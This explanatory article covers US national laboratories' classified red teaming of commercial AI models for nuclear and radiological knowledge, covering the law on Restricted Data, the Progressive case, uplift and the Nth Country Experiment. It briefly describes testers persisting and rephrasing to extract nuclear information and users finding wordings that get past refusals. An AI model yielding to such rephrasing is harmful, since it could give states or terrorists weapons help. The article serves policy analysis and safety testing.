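# Classified testing of AI models for nuclear knowledge at the US national laboratories

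## The laboratories and why they test AI models

Since 2024 the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American nuclear weapons, has tested commercial AI models to see whether they give out dangerous information about nuclear weapons or radioactive materials. Some of this work takes place in classified facilities. The best-known case is Claude, a family of models from Anthropic. According to a November 2024 Axios story, *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, the NNSA began testing Claude that April. Anthropic did not disclose what the testers found.

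### The department, the agency and the laboratories

The Department of Energy runs US energy policy, funds much of the country's physical science and is responsible for its nuclear warheads. The warhead work came first, as the department and its national laboratories grew out of the Manhattan Project, the secret programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. When the White House (2025) launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to science, it compared the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition.

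The department now has seventeen national laboratories. Most mainly do open research, in fields such as particle physics, materials and energy, and publish the results. Three exist chiefly for nuclear weapons and belong to the NNSA. The Congressional Research Service describes the NNSA as a semiautonomous agency within the department, with eight sites in seven states: the three laboratories, four production sites, and a testing and research site in Nevada.

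Scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico designed the first atomic bombs. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California opened in 1952 as a second, competing design laboratory. Sandia National Laboratories, with sites in both states, engineers the non-nuclear parts of warheads. According to an archived NNSA page from 2012, it was responsible for those parts, and for systems engineering, in every US nuclear weapon.

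The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons underground in the early 1990s. Since then, according to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Security* page, scientists have relied on computer modelling and non-nuclear experiments to judge whether ageing warheads still work, under a programme called stockpile stewardship. The laboratories therefore have supercomputers, staff who know nuclear weapons in detail, and buildings where those staff may lawfully discuss secret designs, all of which are useful for testing AI models. The testing also fits a longer change in the laboratories' work. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found the change from nuclear-weapons-only laboratories to general national security laboratories "well underway" years before chatbots became a concern.

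The NNSA's Office of Counterterrorism and Counterproliferation is responsible for the AI tests. (Proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons to states that do not have them.) NNSA's *Counterterrorism and Counterproliferation* page lists the office's core functions as preparing for and responding to nuclear and radiological incidents, and countering adversaries' efforts to acquire and use nuclear capabilities. The office manages the Nuclear Emergency Support Team, on-call specialists who can search for a hidden device, work out how it functions and disable it. The team also surveys background radiation from the air before events such as the Super Bowl, and it sent people to Japan after the Fukushima reactor disaster in 2011.

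The Office of Nuclear Threat Science is the part of the office whose work is closest to testing AI models for nuclear knowledge. Its experts study the devices that terrorists or would-be nuclear states could build, and they help the intelligence agencies spot troubling activity before anyone has a weapon. They routinely judge whether a piece of information would help someone build a device. The whole counterterrorism and counterproliferation office is a fairly small part of the government. In slides from December 2021, before the AI work began, the NNSA (2021) requested $356.2 million for it for the 2022 fiscal year, compared with $1.854 billion for the nonproliferation office.

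### Models, refusals and red teaming

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The frontier models discussed here are language models, which take in text and produce text. A developer builds one by training it to predict, over and over, what comes next in an enormous quantity of writing (web pages, books, scientific papers, computer code). Each prediction is followed by a slight adjustment to the model's weights, the many billions of numbers that determine its output. After training, the weights hold much of the information in the text, but nobody can read a list of facts directly from them, so the practical way to find out what information a model can provide is to ask it questions.

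Some of the text used to train AI models covers nuclear subjects, including physics textbooks, histories of the Manhattan Project, declassified reports and works on reactor engineering. A library holds the same material, but a model can also combine points from separate documents, explain them at the reader's level and answer follow-up questions.

After the main training, companies train their models further to refuse some requests. A physics student and a would-be bomb-maker may send the same request, and the company usually cannot tell them apart. For a few subjects, the possible harm is bad enough that the company accepts turning away some innocent people. However, the knowledge remains in the model's weights, and users sometimes find a wording that gets past the refusal.

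The laboratories test models by red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. Testers try to get dangerous nuclear information out of a model, rephrasing their questions and persisting as a determined user would, and then judge the answers. Judging the answers is harder than getting them, because a confident answer about a weapon may be wrong, and only someone who knows the right answer can tell.

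### The worry

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from a chain reaction that splits atoms of uranium or plutonium. A radiological device, or "dirty bomb", spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. It could contaminate an area and cause panic, but it would be far less destructive.

The worry is that a model might give a state or a terrorist group technical help with either kind of device that would otherwise have to come from a specialist. It might help a government's engineers solve a problem that had stalled their programme, or teach a small group that has no physicist. The NNSA (2022) says that a single nuclear detonation could kill or injure hundreds of thousands of people. Wendin Smith, who led the counterterrorism and counterproliferation office in 2024, told Axios that there was "a national security imperative" to test whether AI could produce outputs that represent nuclear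 or radiological risks.

A bomb-maker needs weapons-usable material as well as knowledge, and an AI model cannot supply the material. The NNSA considers terrorists unlikely to steal or illicitly obtain a significant quantity of it, though it acknowledges that a hostile government could help them. A model's help with nuclear weapons would therefore probably matter most to states and state-backed groups.

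### What presidents have ordered

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave the Energy Secretary 270 days, until late July 2024, to plan the department's tools and testbeds for evaluating AI models and, as far as law and funding allowed, to implement the plan (Federal Register, 2023). At a minimum, the tools had to assess whether a model could generate outputs that posed nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical infrastructure or energy-security threats. The order limited the work to guarding against those threats and also required the department to develop guardrails for models.

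President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025). It also gave his National Security Advisor 45 days to review every national security memorandum issued under Biden and recommend which to rescind.

One of those was National Security Memorandum 25, which Biden had issued on 24 October 2024 and which dealt with nuclear testing of AI in far more detail. In it the White House (2024) made the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute the lead for voluntary, unclassified testing of frontier models, but reserved nuclear risk for the Energy Department. Working mainly through the NNSA, the department was to do the following (the calendar dates are counted from the day of issue):

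- By 21 February 2025, seek to develop the capability for rapid, systematic testing of models for nuclear and radiological risks. This meant infrastructure for classified and unclassified tests, automated evaluations, an interface for human red teamers, and legal and technical means of moving companies' models into the facilities securely.
- By 22 April 2025, use that capability to complete initial evaluations of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it, both as supplied and, where appropriate, after modifications that might improve its performance.
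- By 21 July 2025, and at least once a year afterwards, send the President an assessment with a summary of the findings, a recommendation on whether anything needed correcting, and a statement on whether the testing methods were adequate.

All of these deadlines fell after Biden left office. The memorandum required the assessments to go to the President, and its nuclear provisions do not call for publishing any part of them, including the judgment of the methods' quality.

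On 5 June 2026, more than a year after the 2025 review, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" the earlier memorandum. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed of adoption first. The new memorandum gives the Energy Secretary a role in planning computing facilities, helping companies secure their AI technology (possibly through joint red-team exercises) and applying AI to national security through the Genesis Mission. Its public text does not mention testing models for nuclear knowledge, but it promises a classified annex within 90 days, so outsiders cannot tell whether the nuclear task lapsed or became classified.

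Three days earlier Trump had signed Executive Order 14409. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) requires a classified benchmarking process, but only for cyber capabilities. The Director of the National Security Agency, the government's signals intelligence and code-breaking agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order states that this section does not authorize mandatory licensing. It does not name the Energy Department, though it allows coordination with "other agencies, as appropriate". A model with worrying nuclear knowledge but modest hacking skill would not meet its threshold.

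*U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reads the two June directives as more cautious and custodial than the administration's 2025 stance. That seems right for cyber risk, but the public instructions on nuclear risk have become less detailed, since the specific tasks of 2024 are gone and nothing public has replaced them.

The testing may still be going on, since countering nuclear terrorism is the NNSA's standing job. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) page, last modified in May 2026, still listed adversarial testing of models against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats as an activity. But that was a month before Trump rescinded the 2024 memorandum, and a web page is weak evidence of how much testing goes on.

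This arrangement raises two questions. The first is what cleared experts, whom the government authorises to hold nuclear secrets, can measure that a company's own staff or a university physicist could not test with public knowledge. The second is what developers, other scientists and the public lose when the results are kept secret from them.

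## What the law counts as a nuclear secret

In the United States, information usually becomes secret when an official decides it needs protecting. Nuclear weapons information is the exception, because Congress made it secret from the moment anyone produces it until the government chooses to release it. A language model can therefore produce text that the law may treat as secret even if its developer never saw a classified document, and the developer's staff may have no lawful way to find out whether this has happened.

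### Restricted Data

The law in question is the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which followed an earlier Act of 1946. According to Quist's history, *Security Classification of Information*, Congress used the 1946 Act to continue the Manhattan Project's rigid controls on atomic information in peacetime. Both Acts call the protected information Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), the regulation that puts the 1954 Act into practice and is usually known as Part 1045, repeats the Act's definition. Restricted Data is "all data concerning" any of three subjects:

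- how to design, make or use atomic weapons;
- how to produce special nuclear material, which is chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium;
- how to generate energy from that material.

The definition leaves out data that the government has declassified or formally removed from the category.

Read literally, "all data" about producing energy covers the workings of every nuclear power station. The Act is workable only because *42 U.S.C. § 2162* also requires the government to keep reviewing the category and declassify whatever it can publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security". Decades of such decisions have made most nuclear science public. Part 1045 presumes that basic physics, civilian reactors (but not uranium enrichment technology) and general descriptions of how nuclear materials are produced are unclassified. Detailed designs of nuclear explosives, even retired ones,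 are presumed classified, as are the vulnerabilities of US weapons and the details of critical steps in producing nuclear materials.

Between these areas the department relies on classification guides, which list in detail what is secret and at what level. Some guides are classified, and agencies must restrict even the unclassified ones to people who need them for their work, so an AI company cannot simply look up exactly what is secret.

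People call this arrangement "born secret" or "born classified", meaning that Restricted Data is classified without an official having to decide that it is. The second phrase was in official use by about 1980, when the House Committee on Government Operations printed a paper by the historian Richard Hewlett on the "born-classified" concept. In *AI “Born Secret”?*, an analysis of how the Act might apply to AI, the Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson write that it would cover even an undergraduate's independent discovery. They cite John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton physics student who designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information in 1976. By their account, the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute.

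Under Part 1045, new information that fits the definition counts as Restricted Data only provisionally, until the department's Director of Classification rules on it. The director must consider, among other things, whether knowledgeable people already know it, whether it would help a hostile state or terrorists, and whether publishing it would benefit public discussion. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the director cannot classify it.

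The rule is even stricter for information that a private person generates without a government contract. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify it, in writing, and neither may delegate the decision. The department must then announce the decision in the Federal Register, though it need not reveal any details.

It is unclear how this fits with "born secret". A private person's idea may already be secret under the Act, with the Secretary merely confirming it, or it may become secret only when the Secretary signs. Zhang and Henderson's description of the law is closer to the first reading, but the regulation's wording, that the department "may classify" privately generated information, fits the second better. The difference matters for a company whose model writes millions of answers a day, because the Secretary will not rule on each one.

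The regulation's future is also a little uncertain. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a rule issued that May, would have made Part 1045 expire after five years unless the Secretary extended it. The department withdrew the rule on 9 July after adverse comments, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), but a matching proposal remained open. The Act's definition would remain even if the regulation expired, because only Congress can change it.

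### Other kinds of controlled information

Three other legal categories are easy to confuse with Restricted Data.

| Category | How information enters it | Who may have it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restricted Data | It fits the definition in the Atomic Energy Act | Cleared people who need it for their work |
| National security information | An official classifies it under a presidential order and marks it | Cleared people who need it for their work |
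| Unclassified controlled nuclear information | The Energy Department designates it | People who need it for their work, without a clearance |
| Export-controlled technology | It falls under government export rules | Americans freely; foreigners often only with a licence |

National security information covers most of what people think of as state secrets, such as military plans and intelligence sources. Officials can set a date on which it becomes public automatically, but Restricted Data never expires in this way. A related category, Formerly Restricted Data, is still secret despite its name. It mostly concerns the military use of weapons, and the Energy and Defense Departments have jointly removed it from Restricted Data so that the armed forces can protect it as they protect other defence secrets.

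Unclassified controlled nuclear information is a lower tier. PolicyRisk, a website that summarises regulations, describes it as information that could still contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons. It is easier to share with a company than classified material. The list of nuclear risk indicators that the NNSA gave Anthropic was also controlled but unclassified.

Export controls depend more on who receives information than on whether it is secret. An American engineer may be free to explain a technology to an American colleague but need a licence to explain it to a foreign one, even in the same office. The rules mostly exempt published information, but a company with users abroad still has to consider them, including for answers that contain nothing secret.

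### Who may see it

A person needs both a clearance and a need to know before seeing Restricted Data. A clearance is the government's decision, after a background investigation, that it can trust someone with secrets. The Energy Department grants its own clearances, the highest of which is called Q. Need to know means that the person's job requires that particular information, so a weapons designer with a Q clearance has no general right to read about every weapon. Part 1045 also requires training on what might be Restricted Data, who can decide whether it is, and who must review it before publication.

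People may discuss or store Restricted Data only in facilities that the government has approved, with guarded rooms and separate computer systems. The computer that runs an AI model must also be approved, so testers cannot type a secret question into an ordinary commercial chatbot. This is why a cloud service approved for Secret Restricted Data matters to the tests since 2024.

Private companies can get access to Restricted Data, and the Department of Energy's *Permits for Access to Restricted Data* sets out how they apply. A company that obtained a permit would still face the same limits on publishing the data or sharing it with others.

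### Neither confirm nor deny

Some secret nuclear information is already in books and on websites, through leaks, mistakes or good guesses. Part 1045 forbids people with access to Restricted Data from confirming or expanding on the accuracy or classification of such material. Otherwise, a laboratory physicist's comment could show a reader which of ten conflicting accounts of a weapon is correct.

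The Department of Energy instructs its staff in *Classification Bulletin GEN-16, Revision 2* (2014), known as the "no comment" policy. The revision replaced the phrase "public domain" with "open literature", a sensible change because "public domain" suggests that anyone may use the information freely, but secret information remains secret after it leaks. According to training material from EFCOG, a group of the department's contractors, the policy is not meant to bar cleared staff from all discussion of their work or all use of open sources.

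Denying a false claim about nuclear weapons can reveal as much as confirming a true one. If cleared people publicly corrected every false claim, anyone could identify the true ones by seeing which were left uncorrected. This is a serious problem for testing AI models, because an expert who tells the company that part of a model's answer is wrong has narrowed down what is right. Experts can give this feedback freely among cleared people in an approved facility, but outside it even a score of seven correct answers out of ten could reveal something if readers knew the questions.

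### When public facts add up to a secret

Under Part 1045, a collection of information can be classified even if no single item in it is. This can happen through association, where two or more unclassified facts, combined in a specific way, make a classified statement. As an everyday analogy, a list of staff names and a list of hotel bookings could together show who is on a confidential trip. It can also happen through compilation, where a large number of similar public items may become classified because their selection, arrangement or completeness adds enough value.

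Language models are good at both, since they can draw on thousands of documents and organise what they find around a question. A tester who wrote several hundred nuclear questions, each answerable from a library, and added correct answers and a note on which ones mattered most might also have compiled something the department would classify. Under Part 1045, authors can move the secret parts of their work into a separate classified addendum and publish the rest.

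### The *Progressive* case

The main court test of these ideas came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article called "The H-Bomb Secret" for *The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. He had pieced it together from interviews with scientists and Energy Department employees. In late February the magazine sent the department a copy and asked it to check the technical accuracy. Officials concluded that a significant portion was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine declined, and the government sued on 8 March to stop publication.

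The magazine argued that any diligent reader could find the information, and that other nations already had it or could get it. The government replied that the article contained core information that nobody had published before. It also argued that a court should consider more than whether each fact was public, because the danger lay in combining certain ideas. Hans Bethe, who had led theoretical work at Los Alamos during the war, swore that the public literature did not contain the design ideas in the article. Experts for the defence disagreed in affidavits that *The Progressive* printed in *The United States vs. The Progressive*. One expert wrote that an independent panel might well conclude that many competent scientists could work out the ideas from public documents and reasoning.

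On 26 March Judge Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, granted the government a preliminary injunction after offering the two sides mediation by a panel of five. To his knowledge, it was the first order of its kind against a publication in American history. He did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb needs a large industrial base and a team of capable scientists, but he thought it could help a medium-sized nation develop one faster and avoid dead ends. He also gave weight to Morland's skill in asking the right questions and telling relevant facts from irrelevant ones. He ruled for the government because he thought wrongly allowing publication, which might contribute to nuclear war, would be a worse mistake than wrongly silencing a magazine, though that would seriously infringe the freedom of the press.

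Part of this reasoning is weak. Warren doubted that the information was easy to obtain because only five countries had the hydrogen bomb. But he had just explained that few countries have the industrial base to build one, and that alone could account for the small number.

The defendants returned in June, having discovered that officials had mistakenly declassified two laboratory reports, which then sat on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos for several years. Both sides agreed that one of the reports contained the essential secret. Warren still refused to lift the injunction. He held that the government's mistake had not legally put the reports in the public domain, and he could not tell whether foreign scientists or agents had read them. He found the newspaper and magazine articles the defendants also cited too vague and speculative to count.

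That month MPR (1979) broadcast an interview with Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, who complained that the injunction also stopped him from confirming or denying what other people had published. He found it hard to explain in public what the case was about. The injunction had put him, a journalist without a clearance, under something like the laboratories' no-comment policy.

According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*, the government dropped its case after newspapers published the information, and *The Progressive* printed the article in November 1979. No appeal court ruled on the dispute. Warren's order was only preliminary, so the government had to show a reasonable likelihood of winning but never had to prove its case. It remains undecided whether Congress can make a private person's own reasoning secret without violating the First Amendment's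 guarantee of free speech. The case also left open whether a jury would convict someone for publishing such reasoning.

### When the writer is an AI model

The main criminal provision is the section of the U.S. Code titled *Communication of Restricted Data*. It applies to anyone who has Restricted Data, "lawfully or unlawfully", and communicates it to any person. Someone who does this intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for life. Someone who only has reason to believe that the data will be used in that way commits a lesser offence. The government can also ask a court to stop a person who is about to break the law, as it did in 1979.

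A model is not a person, so someone else would have to be the one communicating. Zhang and Henderson assume it would be the developer, and they see a "high chance" of liability even when the model assembled its answer from public sources. They had no ruling on a model's output to rely on, so they argue by analogy with *The Progressive*, which they acknowledge is not binding.

They note that Warren seemed to treat "reason to believe" as proven once he had found the information harmful. They argue that a developer that studies the dangers of its models and reports them openly could make it easier for the government to prove its case against the developer. Anthropic, for example, wrote in October 2024 that models were substantially closer to posing real risks in areas including nuclear weapons.

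The analogy is imperfect because, before Warren ruled, senior officials had telephoned and met the magazine's staff and told them that the article contained Restricted Data. A developer gets no such notice about a particular answer from its model, and a general warning about future models doesn't tell it that a specific paragraph is secret. A court could easily find that a developer lacked "reason to believe", at least until the government had told it what its model could do.

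The legal position also depends on what the model has written. If it repeats a fact that leaked years ago, the fact is still Restricted Data, because under Part 1045 an unauthorised release does not declassify information. The department will consider declassifying it if the disclosure is authoritative or credible enough. It is far less clear whether the developer has committed an offence. Its model may have learned the fact from a public web page, along with a dozen false versions, and the no-comment policy prevents cleared staff from telling the company which version is genuine.

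If the model instead assembles a sensitive point from open scientific papers, the law is mostly unsettled. Under the rule on association, the department can treat such a combination as secret. But if the developer has no government contract, the rule on privately generated information seems to require a written decision by the Secretary or Deputy Secretary. *The Progressive* is the closest precedent, but it fits imperfectly. Warren relied partly on the skill Morland brought to the work, and a model makes some of that skill available to anyone who uses it. This makes the answer more dangerous, but it also makes it harder to argue that the combination is still a secret. Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects a model's output.

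The Act's definition of Restricted Data does not mention accuracy, so a confident but wrong description of a weapon is arguably still "data concerning" its design. But before classifying new information, the department must reasonably expect its release to cause undue risk, and a design that does not work will seldom meet that test. Part 1045 still requires people to protect a false answer that might contain Restricted Data until a trained classifier has reviewed it. An expert's finding that the answer is wrong may be sensitive too.

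If an employee of an AI company who has no clearance reads a correct secret on the screen, reading it is very unlikely to be a crime. The Act punishes communicating Restricted Data. Zhang and Henderson note that it also punishes receiving it, but they describe the same requirement of intent or reason to believe, which someone doing safety work would not normally meet. Forwarding the answer to a colleague is communication, however, and the law offers little reassurance if the employee now suspects that the answer is genuine. Part 1045 applies to "any person" who generates material that might contain Restricted Data, and it requires the department to review such material before public release. On a plain reading, a company that wants to publish transcripts of its nuclear red teaming should therefore submit them first. The regulation also requires people to mark and protect unreviewed material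 as though it were secret, which a company without an approved facility cannot do properly.

Zhang and Henderson raise the larger possibility that a model's weights might themselves be born secret. If a developer keeps the weights private and filters what the model writes, perhaps only the outputs could be Restricted Data. If it publishes the weights, and anyone can get nuclear information out of them, some or all of the weights might be secret from the moment training put the information there. Nobody has tested this in court, and it would be hard to apply, since nobody can yet reliably identify which weights hold a given fact. A simpler, practical concern is that a developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish thresholds and a clear route to testing before release, partly because smaller developers lack the largest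 companies' informal contacts with officials.

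## What it would mean for a model to give away nuclear knowledge

Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes the worry as models giving users "dangerous technical knowledge". The phrase covers several kinds of help, some of which would hardly matter, and the importance of each depends on what the user could have done without the model.

### Four kinds of help

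A model could help someone who wants a nuclear weapon in four ways:

- It could repeat a fact that is already public.
- It could gather facts from many public documents and arrange them around the user's problem.
- It could work out something that appears nowhere in its training text, as a physicist does when deriving a new result.
- It could help with practical problems, for example when the user describes something that keeps failing in a workshop and asks why.

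If a model produces a correct and sensitive statement, a tester cannot always tell from the output whether the model worked it out by reasoning or learned it from a leaked document on an obscure web page.

The usual measure of danger is uplift, which is how much a model raises someone's chance of success compared with the other means available to them. If a student could find a fact in ten seconds with a search engine, a model that repeats it gives the student no uplift, however alarming the answer looks in a transcript. Uplift therefore depends on who is asking and what else they could use.

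| What the model does | Compared with a library | Compared with a search engine | Compared with a hired physicist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeats a public fact | Quicker, with the same content | About the same | Less reliable |
| Gathers scattered facts | Saves months of reading | Saves the reading and sorting | Far cheaper, with more mistakes |
| Works out something new | A library cannot do this | A search engine cannot do this | Similar, if the answer is right |
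| Helps with practical problems | Books seldom cover the exact problem | Finds only problems that someone has posted | Cannot see or handle the equipment |

The physicist is the most demanding comparison, but if a terrorist group approaches physicists, they may refuse or go to the police, and each one is another witness. A model costs little and is available at any hour, though the company that runs it may be monitoring the conversation.

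Uplift can also be negative. A user who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one may spend a year working from a wrong answer that the model stated confidently. In 2025 the nuclear historian Alex Wellerstein tried some informal prompts on Google's Gemini and other models and got garbled versions of historical bombs. *AI Nuclear Weapons* (2025), a post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money that collects some of his attempts, answers "Definitely not" to the question of whether AI could help people build nuclear weapons. A few casual prompts don't support so strong a conclusion, since Wellerstein was not trying to extract the most the models could do, and newer models have since replaced them.

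### The argument that knowledge is not the obstacle

Many nuclear specialists doubt that a model that discussed nuclear weapons freely would change much. They point out that the physics is about eighty years old and that states have built nuclear weapons without help from chatbots. In their view, the hard part is getting weapons-usable material. If they are right, such a model would embarrass its developer but add little to the danger.

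The age of the physics is the weakest of these points. The basic science has become public over eighty years, but detailed designs are still secret. Much of what a bomb-maker would want is also scattered through the open literature. Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group founded by atomic scientists in 1945, argued in October 2025 that a model might combine information from many separate publications. Each could be harmless alone but sensitive in combination, which is why the Energy Department has a rule on association.

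One reply is that the synthesis would have to be correct, and Wellerstein's results suggest that in 2025 it often was not. Another is that people could already do this with older tools. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Lackner and Kara, 2025) reports on discussions between AI developers and nuclear security experts, some of whom noted that software could sift large amounts of data quickly before the latest models. They were discussing attacks on nuclear sites, but the point applies to weapons research too, though it is weaker when a model can also explain what it finds.

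Nine states have nuclear weapons, and the earliest had no example to copy. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) estimates that roughly ten technologically advanced states without nuclear weapons know the complete fuel cycle, the chain of processes that produces nuclear material. Politics has kept those states from building weapons, and a chatbot would not change that.

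But the record mostly covers states that succeeded, and the governments a model might help most are those that gave up or never started because the work looked too hard. The network run by the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan sold uranium enrichment technology to other governments, which suggests that some of them thought know-how and equipment were worth paying for.

The point about material has the most support. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, lists what a nation would need to build a bomb, besides the will to do so. The list includes enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, money, institutions able to manage a large construction project, and physicists, chemists and other specialists. A model could do only part of the specialists' work.

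The Frontier Model Forum takes the same view in *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), where it argues that someone planning an attack would be held back mainly by the difficulty of getting good enough material, and much less by a lack of dangerous knowledge. The Forum is an industry body founded by leading AI developers, so this conclusion is convenient for its members. The Forum also paid for the workshops that Lackner and Kara describe, so the two publications are not independent. More importantly, the workshops excluded weapons design because experts said it was difficult to make progress on it without classified information. They therefore provide little evidence about how much a model's knowledge of weapons would help someone who already had the material.

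Material and knowledge are also less separate than the argument implies. Enriching uranium or producing plutonium is a technical problem with its own secrets, so a model that helped a government's engineers run an enrichment plant would be helping that government obtain material. The same help would be of little use to a small group, which could not build the plant.

### The Nth Country Experiment

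In the 1960s Lawrence Livermore, then called the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, tested whether a few capable physicists who knew nothing about weapons could produce a credible bomb design from unclassified sources. After France exploded its first nuclear weapon in 1960, American analysts had stopped asking which country would be fourth and begun to worry about the "Nth country", meaning any number of further states.

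The fullest public account is National Security Archive (2025), a collection of declassified records published by a research institute in Washington. The experiment began in spring 1964 with two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson from Berkeley and David Pipkorn from the University of Illinois. Robert Selden, from the University of Wisconsin, joined in March 1965. Pipkorn left in 1966 for a regular job at the laboratory, and Dobson and Selden finished the work.

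They could read anything in the open literature and use the laboratory's computers for unclassified calculations, but they had to avoid all contact with secret information. Even so, the laboratory gave them Q clearances, because any design they produced would be secret from the moment they created it. Laboratory staff acted as the support teams a real country would have, and answered the physicists' technical questions in writing. This kept anyone from giving hints through what James Frank, the weapons designer who coordinated the questions, called "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions".

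The laboratory planned for one year, but the work took about two and a half, mostly part-time. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) puts the total effort at three person-years. The physicists had a rough design by the end of 1965 and submitted their final report in December 1966. The experiment formally ended on 10 April 1967 with a "hypothetical test", since nobody built the device.

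In the public parts of the report, the physicists say their design was credible without a real test, but they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one. They also say their task did not include judging how hard it would be for an actual country to get nuclear weapons, a caution that people who cite the experiment often leave out.

Dobson and Selden learned whether the design would have worked only after their last briefing at Livermore. Dobson later recalled Frank telling them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order as Hiroshima.

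The Department of Energy has blacked out the two statements in which Frank summarised the outcome, along with most of the design, most of the technical appendices and the bibliography. Every item in the bibliography was public, so the department evidently thinks that knowing which public sources are useful is worth protecting. This supports Stephenson's point about synthesis.

Lawrence Radiation Laboratory records list a separate full design report and mark its contents "SRD", for Secret Restricted Data. When a member of the public requested it through MuckRock, a website that helps people request government records, the NNSA said it had found the document but that a declassification review would not be finished "for quite a long time".

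The experiment supports the view that knowledge is not the obstacle, at least for the design. If three newly trained physicists could do the work in the 1960s with a library and a slow computer, a good physicist today would need a chatbot even less. The costs also support this view. The design took three person-years, while the report estimated that a typical plutonium reactor and its associated plants would cost $60 million in the money of the day and require several hundred employees every year.

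Frank did not believe that just any three physicists could have done it, however. Livermore hired selectively, especially for postdoctoral positions, and he placed these three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. The result shows only what very good people can do with public sources, and a model could make a bigger difference to average people.

The summary report also describes a difficulty that a modern language model would ease. The physicists lacked what Frank called the "vital feedback process" of explaining and defending their ideas to equally talented colleagues. They wrote that early on they put off some questions and never asked others because they didn't want to look foolish. They also spent much time wording their requests and working out what the replies meant. A chatbot would have let them ask as many naive questions as they liked, though its answers might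 not have been good enough.

### Skill that nobody writes down

Building a nuclear weapon takes more than a design on paper. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that much of the knowledge needed is held by people rather than recorded in "words, equations, or diagrams". Sociologists call this tacit knowledge, and the usual example is riding a bicycle, which nobody learns from a manual. In weapons work it includes the skills of machinists, metalworkers and electronics engineers, and designers' judgment about which calculations to trust.

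MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude from this that if countries stopped designing nuclear weapons and no new generation learned from the old one, the weapons would in an important sense have been uninvented, even with every document still in the archive. Anyone who wanted them again would have to do something closer to reinventing them than copying them.

The early history of the bomb gives them some support. According to an article in The Independent that summarised the research, the Manhattan Project's physicists at first thought that the hard part would be producing the material and that turning it into a bomb would be comparatively simple. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because its task would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

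Frank, who had just watched three people succeed on paper, held a similar view. He told officials that stolen official blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would find it much harder to transfer knowledge and understanding.

The Nth Country result and the tacit knowledge argument are compatible because they concern different stages of the work. Dobson and Selden wrote a design, apparently with enough engineering detail for a machine shop to work from. No machine shop tried to build it, so the experiment didn't show how hard that would have been.

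It is less clear how far tacit knowledge protects against a language model. A model trained on text cannot repeat what nobody has written, and Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety researcher, has made a related argument about secret nuclear data missing from the training text. But Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Spinardi and MacKenzie's definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly", which covers two kinds of skill. Some skills cannot be put into words. Others are missing from the nuclear literature only because nobody wrote them down, or because the people who knew them worked in secret. Machinists and electronics engineers in ordinary industry have written a great deal about similar problems, and a model can draw on that.

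Allison and Herzog expect models to erode this barrier. They suggest that models trained on scientific papers, simulation data and technical manuals may be able to guide less experienced people through the last stages of making a weapon. They offer no experiment in which a model gave this kind of help, and running one openly would be hard to justify. They base their case on how quickly AI has improved at science and engineering in general. This progress is a good reason to test for such help, but it does not show that models can already give it.

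Of the four kinds of help, practical advice is also the hardest to test with a list of questions. A user with a failing process needs a long exchange in which the model suggests a change and the user tries it and reports back. A quiz with one correct answer per question would not test most of this.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how uplift can look both large and small. Suppose a small group has a 0.001 chance of getting enough weapons-usable material and, if it does, a 0.2 chance of managing everything else. If a model's help raised the second chance to 0.4, the group's overall chance of success would double, but only from 0.0002 to 0.0004.

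| | Chance of getting material | Chance of managing the rest | Chance of a weapon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without the model | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.0002 |
| With the model | 0.001 | 0.4 | 0.0004 |

The model has doubled the group's chance of building a weapon, but the increase is only two in ten thousand. A company could truthfully report either figure, and readers would get very different impressions.

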